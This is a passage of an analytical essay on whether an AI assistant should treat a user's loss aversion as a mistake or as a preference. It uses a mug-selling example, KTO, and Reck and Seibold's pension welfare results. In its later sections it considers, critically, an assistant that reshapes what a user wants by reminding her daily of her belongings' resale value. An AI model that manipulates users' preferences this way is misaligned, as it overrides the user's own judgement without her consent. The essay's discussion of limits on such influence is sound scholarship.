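*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses prospect theory, to train language models on human feedback. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, a typical person values a gain of *x* at *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* at −2.25*x*^0.88. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) replaces these curves with a smoother one that is easier to optimise, and replaces 2.25 with two adjustable weights, one for outputs that people labelled desirable and one for those labelled undesirable. Training makes the model more likely to produce desirable outputs and less likely to produce undesirable ones, compared with a reference point based on its outputs in general.

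Ethayarajh and colleagues describe loss aversion as a bias in people's perceptions, yet they build it into KTO's training objective. Their main reason is that KTO matched or exceeded a leading method that needs pairs of outputs to compare, in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They also found similar features in several existing methods and suggest this partly explains why those methods work. These reasons don't depend on whether a person's loss weight is a mistake.

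Later researchers have treated KTO mainly as an engineering tool. *MR-Align* (2025) draws on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026) describes the two weights as a way to handle data with far more examples of one label than the other. A weight chosen for that purpose isn't an estimate of how much anyone minds a loss. The "losses" in KTO also aren't things that people give up, so the method itself wouldn't teach a model what to do about the mug.

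### One loss weight for everyone

Even designers who were sure of Model A would need to know how much to correct each person. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Anyone who values small sums in proportion to their size should accept only if her loss weight is below 10/12, or about 0.83. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60 percent accepted, compared with 28 percent of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Experts had predicted that about 30 percent of each group would accept, and only a tenth of the experts said they would take the bet themselves.

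Only 39 percent of the Americans in the sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, so they weren't simply keen on gambling. Using longer series of questions, Chapman and colleagues estimated that about half of Americans give losses less weight than gains. They also found that loss aversion is more common among people with high cognitive ability. This is evidence against the view that loss aversion comes mainly from difficulty with calculation, but it doesn't show that the more able group is right.

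Suppose the designers gave everyone a loss weight of 2 and halved every asking price for a good in use. One neighbour gives losses no extra weight and asks $8 for his mug because it is worth $8 to him. The software would halve that to $4 and accept an offer of $6, leaving him $2 worse off. Another neighbour has a loss weight of 0.8 and asks $3.20 for a mug worth $4 to her. The software would halve that to $1.60 and might sell the mug for $2.

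These bets involved money, and the share of people who are loss averse about mugs may be quite different. The software can estimate the woman's own loss weight for mugs by comparing her choices about the mugs in her kitchen with her choices about those at her stall, but it can't do this for most people because they don't have a stall.

### Evidence from outside the two frames

Besides showing the woman her two prices, the software could explain the case for each and let her choose again. If she lowered her kitchen price to $4, that would favour Model A, and if she kept both prices, it would favour Model B. This assumes that the explanation helps her see what she wants and doesn't talk her into something. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles and found that some participants changed their minds about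 which answer was rational. An experimenter could test the assumption by giving some owners the case for $4 first and others the case for $8 first. If both groups settled on the same price, we would have learned something about their preferences. If each group followed the argument it heard first, the explanation would only be another way of framing the choice.

The software could also let her choose her frame by asking, before any offer arrives, whether she would like to start thinking of the kitchen mug as stock. She might agree because she sees her reluctance to sell as a nuisance, but she would also agree if Model B were true, because treating the mug as stock would spare her the $4 cost of losing it. Refusing is ambiguous too, since a faulty planner might double the loss as soon as she imagined moving the mug to the stock box. Her answer is informative only if we assume that her loss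 weight doesn't affect how she chooses between frames. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a similar problem with temptation. Someone might be happier without access to candy but never remove it herself, because doing so would make her feel weak.

Another possibility is an advance instruction. Suppose she tells the software to sell any mug in the house for more than $4, but turns down $6 when a buyer asks her directly. If we treat the instruction as her real view, we assume that she judges better from a distance. That seems right for Alice and the donuts, but distance can also make people forget what something is like. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study in which heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. They valued it less when they weren't craving, even though they knew that their present state wouldn't affect how they felt later. The woman might similarly name a low price because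 she isn't thinking about her morning coffee.

An instruction may also change what it is meant to measure, because a sale she half expects may hurt less. The software could then be right to sell for $6 even if her earlier refusals were not mistakes.

Reports of feeling might let us avoid the question of mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that if we can measure how happy people are in each situation, we don't need to know whether their choices were rational. They recommend comparing whole groups that face different situations, because people who choose differently from the same options probably want different things. For instance, Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that people who were likely to be smokers were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes.

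An experimenter who bought back mugs from randomly chosen owners could make the same kind of comparison for the $6 offer. If the sellers felt better off than the owners who kept their mugs, that would support selling, whichever model was true of their choices. But this assumes that reported feelings measure everything that matters to owners, and an owner who wants to keep her mug for its own sake would deny that.

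## What a learner should do while the question is open

The buyer who offered $6 for the kitchen mug wants an answer, and refusing is as much a decision as accepting. So the software has to act without knowing whether the woman's loss weight is an error or part of what she wants. Economists approach problems like this by expressing the disputed judgement as a single number and working out which decisions depend on it.

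### Putting a number on the dispute

Goldin and Reck's *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2022) used this method to study defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, such as the pension contribution rates that Bernheim studied. Their "as-if cost" is the cost that would explain why so many people keep the default. Part of it may be real, such as the effort of comparing plans, and part may be a mistake, such as overestimating that effort. They write π for the share that makes people worse off, and subtract only that share when calculating an employee's welfare.

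If π is low enough, the best policy is to make everyone choose, for instance by having no default. But Goldin and Reck prove that if π is high enough, this is the worst policy, because it puts people through a cost they had good reason to avoid. Picking the default that the fewest people want to leave may then be better. At the firm they studied, the best policy changed when π reached 8 percent of the as-if cost, or about $160 for the median employee.

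Goldin and Reck mention the endowment effect as a case where π could be anything from 0 to 1. For the mug, π is the *normative weight*, the share of the woman's gain-loss utility that counts as part of her welfare. If the software sells the kitchen mug for $6 without warning, she gains $2 in ordinary utility, but her choices imply a loss of another $4. Her welfare changes by

2 − 4π.

The sale therefore helps her only if π is below one half. The break-even point rises with the offer, from one quarter at $5 to three quarters at $7. It also depends on the model. In Kőszegi and Rabin's version, she enjoys the unexpected money but feels the loss of the mug more strongly, so the change is 2 − 6π and the sale helps only if π is below one third.

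A value of π between 0 and 1 can describe either the loss itself or the designers' uncertainty about it. If parting with the mug feels only as bad as losing $1, for example, π is a quarter. If the designers instead see a one in four chance that the whole loss counts and otherwise think none of it does, the average π is also a quarter, and the expected gain from selling is $1.

Designers may want to be more cautious than an average allows. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, model a planner who doesn't know which frame reveals a person's true preferences. If the planner dislikes this uncertainty, he values policies that do well whichever frame is right. For the mug, though, the choice depends on the kind of caution. A designer who wants to avoid the worst outcome keeps the mug at any price below $8, because a sale might leave the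 woman worse off than she is now. A designer who wants to avoid the biggest mistake is undecided at $6, because wrongly selling and wrongly keeping would each cost the woman $2.

### Changing the price or the reference point

Whether to spring a sale on the woman depends entirely on π, but some other decisions don't. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, define welfare as

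ordinary utility + π × gain-loss utility,

where π is either 0 or 1. They then ask what happens to people's welfare when a policy changes a price or a reference point.

They divide the result into two parts. The *direct effect* is what the change does to someone who goes on choosing as before, and the *behavioural effect* is what she gains or loses by choosing differently. For a small change in the reference point,

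change in welfare = π × direct effect + (1 − π) × behavioural effect.

If π is 1, she was already choosing what was best for her, so a slightly different choice makes almost no difference, just as a step away from the top of a hill hardly changes a walker's height. Her welfare changes mainly because she now compares her situation with a different standard. If π is 0, that comparison doesn't count, but she was choosing badly, so the change in her choices matters.

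Reck and Seibold prove that in most models of loss aversion the two effects never oppose each other. If a person comes to regard less of a good as hers, her losses shrink and she is less likely to keep more of it than is worth having. People can therefore favour the change whether they think the loss weight is a bias or a preference.

The mug shows the same pattern. Suppose the woman comes to see her kitchen mug as stock, with no other change in how she feels about it:

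| Offer | What she does once the mug is stock | Gain from the change if π = 0 | Gain from the change if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | Keeps it, as before | $0 | $0 |
| $6 | Sells it, where before she kept it | $2 | $2 |
| $9 | Sells it, as before, but feels no loss | $0 | $4 |

The size of the gain can depend on π, but the change never makes her worse off. The software can't rank a surprise sale at $6 against keeping the mug by the test of unambiguous choice. It can rank selling a mug she sees as stock above keeping a mug she sees as hers to use, because the first is better for her at either value of π.

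For a price change the formula is different:

change in welfare = direct effect + (1 − π) × behavioural effect.

The direct effect, more money for the same mug, is good for the woman on either view, but the value of changing her behaviour depends on whether she was making a mistake. Suppose someone who wants her to sell adds $2.50 to the buyer's $6, and she accepts the $8.50. If π is 0, she gains $4.50 and the donor spends $2.50, for a total gain of $2. If π is 1, she gains only 50 cents, so together they lose $2.

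### Two ways to delay retirement

Reck and Seibold applied their method to German workers born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. These workers were about thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reached that age than expected from the pattern at nearby ages, even though the pension rules discouraged stopping at exactly that point. Reck and Seibold attribute this to loss aversion about free time. They estimate that people act as if each month of work past the normal age cost them an extra 46 percent of their monthly gross pay.

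Two simulated reforms would each delay retirement by 4.5 months on average. One raises the normal retirement age to 66, which changes the reference point. The other keeps it at 65 but raises the pension bonus for working longer from 6 to 10.44 percent a year, which changes the price of retiring.

| Average effect per worker, in euros | Normal age raised to 66 | Bonus raised to 10.44 percent |
|---|---|---|
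| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Workers' welfare if π = 0 | +1,280 | +9,960 |
| Workers' welfare if π = 1 | +2,391 | +1,217 |
| Total if π = 0 | +7,638 | +8,219 |
| Total if π = 1 | +8,749 | −523 |

Raising the normal retirement age does good on either view. The larger bonus does about as much good as that if people retire early by mistake, but slightly more harm than good if they really mind working past the normal age. The best bonus would be 20.4 percent if π is 0 and 7.8 percent if π is 1, so a government has to take a position on π to set the bonus well.

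A higher normal retirement age often comes with lower pensions for people who retire before it. When Reck and Seibold included such a cut, the totals stayed the same, but the average worker ended up €2,379 worse off if π is 0 and €1,268 worse off if π is 1. So a change in reference points can be good overall but bad for the people whose reference points move. The software works for one woman, so it should count only what she gains.

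### When the two views disagree

Workers may also be loss averse about income. Someone who retires at 63 may feel poorer once the normal age is 66, because she compares her income with what she would have had by working until then. This feeling counts if π is 1 but not if π is 0. Reck and Seibold estimate that 13 percent of the people who retire at exactly the normal age would otherwise have stopped sooner, which suggests some loss aversion of this kind. When they allow for it, raising the age to 66 still gains €7,630 per worker if π is 0, but only €2,713 if π is 1.

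If π is 1, the reform would do harm if that share were above 18 percent, whereas if π is 0, it would do good until the share reached about 40 percent. The estimate of 13 percent isn't far below 18, and it rests on assumptions about when people would have retired without a normal age. The agreement about German pensions is therefore less secure than it looks from the first set of results.

The proof also assumes that each further bit of loss hurts as much as the last. If each further bit hurts less, someone very far below her reference point has little reason to change what she does, because a bit more of the good would barely reduce how much the loss hurts. Reck and Seibold show in their appendix that an impossibly high reference point can then be harmless if π is 0, because it no longer distorts people's choices, whereas it makes them miserable if π is 1.

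A more important assumption for the mug, shared by both views so far, is that its ordinary value is $4. Suppose instead that it is worth $8 to the woman and she undervalues it whenever she thinks of it as stock. Her choices would be the same, but seeing the kitchen mug as stock would lead her to sell it for $6 and lose $2, whatever the value of π. Reck and Seibold call this possibility gain discounting and set it aside because psychological and brain research links this kind of behaviour to losses. That is a reasonable basis for a general model, but it doesn't show which of this woman's prices is right. Infante and colleagues raised the same problem about the sellers and choosers at Simon Fraser, and π doesn't help with it.

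### Sell, keep, ask or plan ahead

The software could sell the mug, keep it, ask the woman when the offer arrives, or raise the possibility of selling before it does. The table compares each policy with keeping the mug, assuming that the mug's ordinary value is $4 and that contacting her takes time and attention worth *c* dollars to her.

| Policy | What happens | Gain if π = 0 | Gain if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
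| Sell | She finds the mug gone | 2 | −2 |
| Keep | She never hears of the offer | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | She refuses | −*c* | −*c* |
| Ask | She agrees but still feels the loss | 2 − *c* | −2 − *c* |
| Plan ahead | She comes to see the mug as stock and sells | 2 − *c* | 2 − *c* |
| Plan ahead | She still wants to use it and refuses | −*c* | −*c* |

Asking her has limited value. Suppose the designers think π is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Selling and keeping then both have an expected gain of zero. An answer that revealed π would let the software sell only when a sale gains $2, which is half the time, so the answer would be worth $1 on average. If she would pay more than $1 to avoid the interruption, she is better off if the software decides without asking, unless she values being asked. Goldin and Reck's warning about making everyone choose applies here too. A woman who gets thirty small offers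 a week might find the questions worse than a few bad sales.

In Goldin and Reck's model, the pull of the default disappears once people have to choose. But the woman still owns the mug when she answers, so a question can bring out the same reluctance that the software has to interpret. "Would you sell your mug for $6?" prompts her to think about losing it, and she will probably say no. If the software asks, "Which would you rather have, the mug or $6?", it puts her in the position of the choosers in the mug experiments, despite the neutral wording. She will probably take the $6, though she may still miss the mug later.

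No wording avoids this problem entirely. In *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal for governing how AI systems change what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that asking for a preference also helps to form it. The software could ask both questions and act if the answers agree. If they differ, they only confirm that $6 lies between her two prices, and the software should tell her so and let her decide.

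Her answer may also change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked about 400 people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When people saw the same pair again, they changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Selling a mug is much less serious, but the software still shouldn't turn one reply about a difficult offer into a permanent rule.

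Planning ahead does best in the table because, if it works, the woman gains whether her loss weight is a bias or a preference. But she may start to expect a sale that never happens, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's model a half-expected sale can be worse than no sale. The software should therefore wait until it has a buyer who will keep his offer open for a few days.

The warning may also fail to change how she sees the mug. Goette and colleagues found that sellers hardly adjusted their prices even when a forced exchange was almost certain, and Reck and Seibold acknowledge in a 2025 presentation that researchers haven't settled where reference points come from. But if she is free to refuse, a failed warning only interrupts her. If the software sells regardless, a failed warning leaves the same risk as a surprise sale.

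### A house full of stock

If it is good for the woman to see one mug as stock, the same reasoning applies to her teapot, her chairs and her house. The goal of raising her welfare whatever the value of π would then favor software that keeps reminding her that everything she owns has a price. She would also be easier for the software to serve, because someone who treats everything as stock has only one price for each thing, whether she is buying or selling.

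Reck and Seibold faced the same difficulty with pensions. They note that, taken at face value, their main results imply that governments should raise the normal retirement age as far as possible. They give several reasons not to go that far. People may also be loss averse about income, a higher age is unpopular because it comes with pension cuts, and workers may not believe that 80 is a normal age to retire. In the published article, they claim benefits only for "local increases".

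The first of these reasons also applies to the mug, because a woman who sees everything as stock may start to count on money that never comes. The other two concern whether a government could carry out the policy, not whether doing so would be wrong. An assistant that talks to the woman every day might persuade her where a letter from the pension office couldn't.

The calculation also assumes that a mug is worth $4 in use however she thinks of it. But people who see their belongings as stock may enjoy them less, worry about chipping them, or never form the attachments that Cohen thinks we have reason to value. Suppose the woman has twenty things in her kitchen and each becomes worth 50 cents less to her once she sees it as stock. If she then sells one at a gain of $2, she loses $9.50 on the other nineteen.

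The result also depends on when the woman's situation is judged. When π is 1, Reck and Seibold judge it by her new reference point, after the change, so selling the mug for $6 is a gain of $2 even though it is a loss of $2 by the reference point she has now. If she values her reluctance to part with the mug, and doesn't see it only as a pain she would like to avoid, it's hard to see why the software may first remove that reluctance and then count the sale as a success.

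### Limits on changing what she wants

Kanwal and Tran describe work by Carroll and colleagues (2024) on AI systems whose actions can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's preferences as part of the situation that the system affects. They show that inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences people reveal in demonstrations, while training on human feedback favours the ones people have after dealing with the system.

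Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious test, under which a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in the model. A policy of turning the kitchen mug into stock and selling it for $6 would fail, because the sale is bad by the woman's preferences as someone who drinks from the mug. Selling it for $9 would pass. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so following the test would often mean doing nothing. This isn't much of a problem for the mug, since she would only miss some sales below one of her own prices. It would be a serious problem for a tutor or a doctor, whose job includes changing what people want.

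Kanwal and Tran think AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so they propose limits on that influence. One is *reflective endorsement*, which requires that a person not look back and wish things had gone otherwise, judged by the preferences she has at the end. This would protect the woman from a sale she comes to regret, but it would also let the software get her to see everything in her house as stock, provided it changed her view so thoroughly that she no longer minded. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preferences, her later ones or neither. Here it seems safest to require that a change satisfy both. The software could then change how she sees the mug only if she wants the change now and is still glad of it afterwards.

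This differs from requiring her to accept $6 now. She can refuse to sell a mug she uses and still want help to become less attached to her crockery, perhaps because the cupboards are full. Her agreement wouldn't prove that her loss weight was a mistake, but the software can have her permission without that proof. Kanwal and Tran mention consent only in passing, in connection with medicine, but it deserves a larger role here. To consent properly, she would have to know that the software expects her to accept lower offers afterwards, and her consent would cover the mugs she had in mind but not the teapot.

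A sale is also hard to undo. Kanwal and Tran propose that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future. The software could suggest that she put the mug in the stock box for a week and drink from another one. If she misses it, she can take it back. Either way, she and the software learn something about whether she wants to keep it before it is sold. The software could also look for a buyer who would let her buy the mug back. Under Kanwal and Tran's proposal, it shouldn't sell a mug she can't replace while it is still unsure whether she wants to keep it.

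They would also prohibit a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate. The software could tell her that similar mugs sell for $6, or that people often overestimate how much a loss will hurt. It couldn't tell her that nobody keeps old mugs any more. This limit rules out lies, but a system can still change a reference point by mentioning the resale value of her things every morning.

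For that reason Kanwal and Tran also want to cap how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. A cap might allow the software to mention a real offer for one mug but prohibit the daily valuations. Applying it requires a judgement about what would have happened without the software, and a woman who runs a market stall might have started to see the things in her kitchen as stock anyway. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the cap and the comparison to designers. They also argue for stricter requirements for systems with more influence. Software that only answers buyers' messages could pass on an offer with few checks, but an assistant that also plans her meals and reminds her what to buy should get her permission before listing the contents of her cupboards as inventory.
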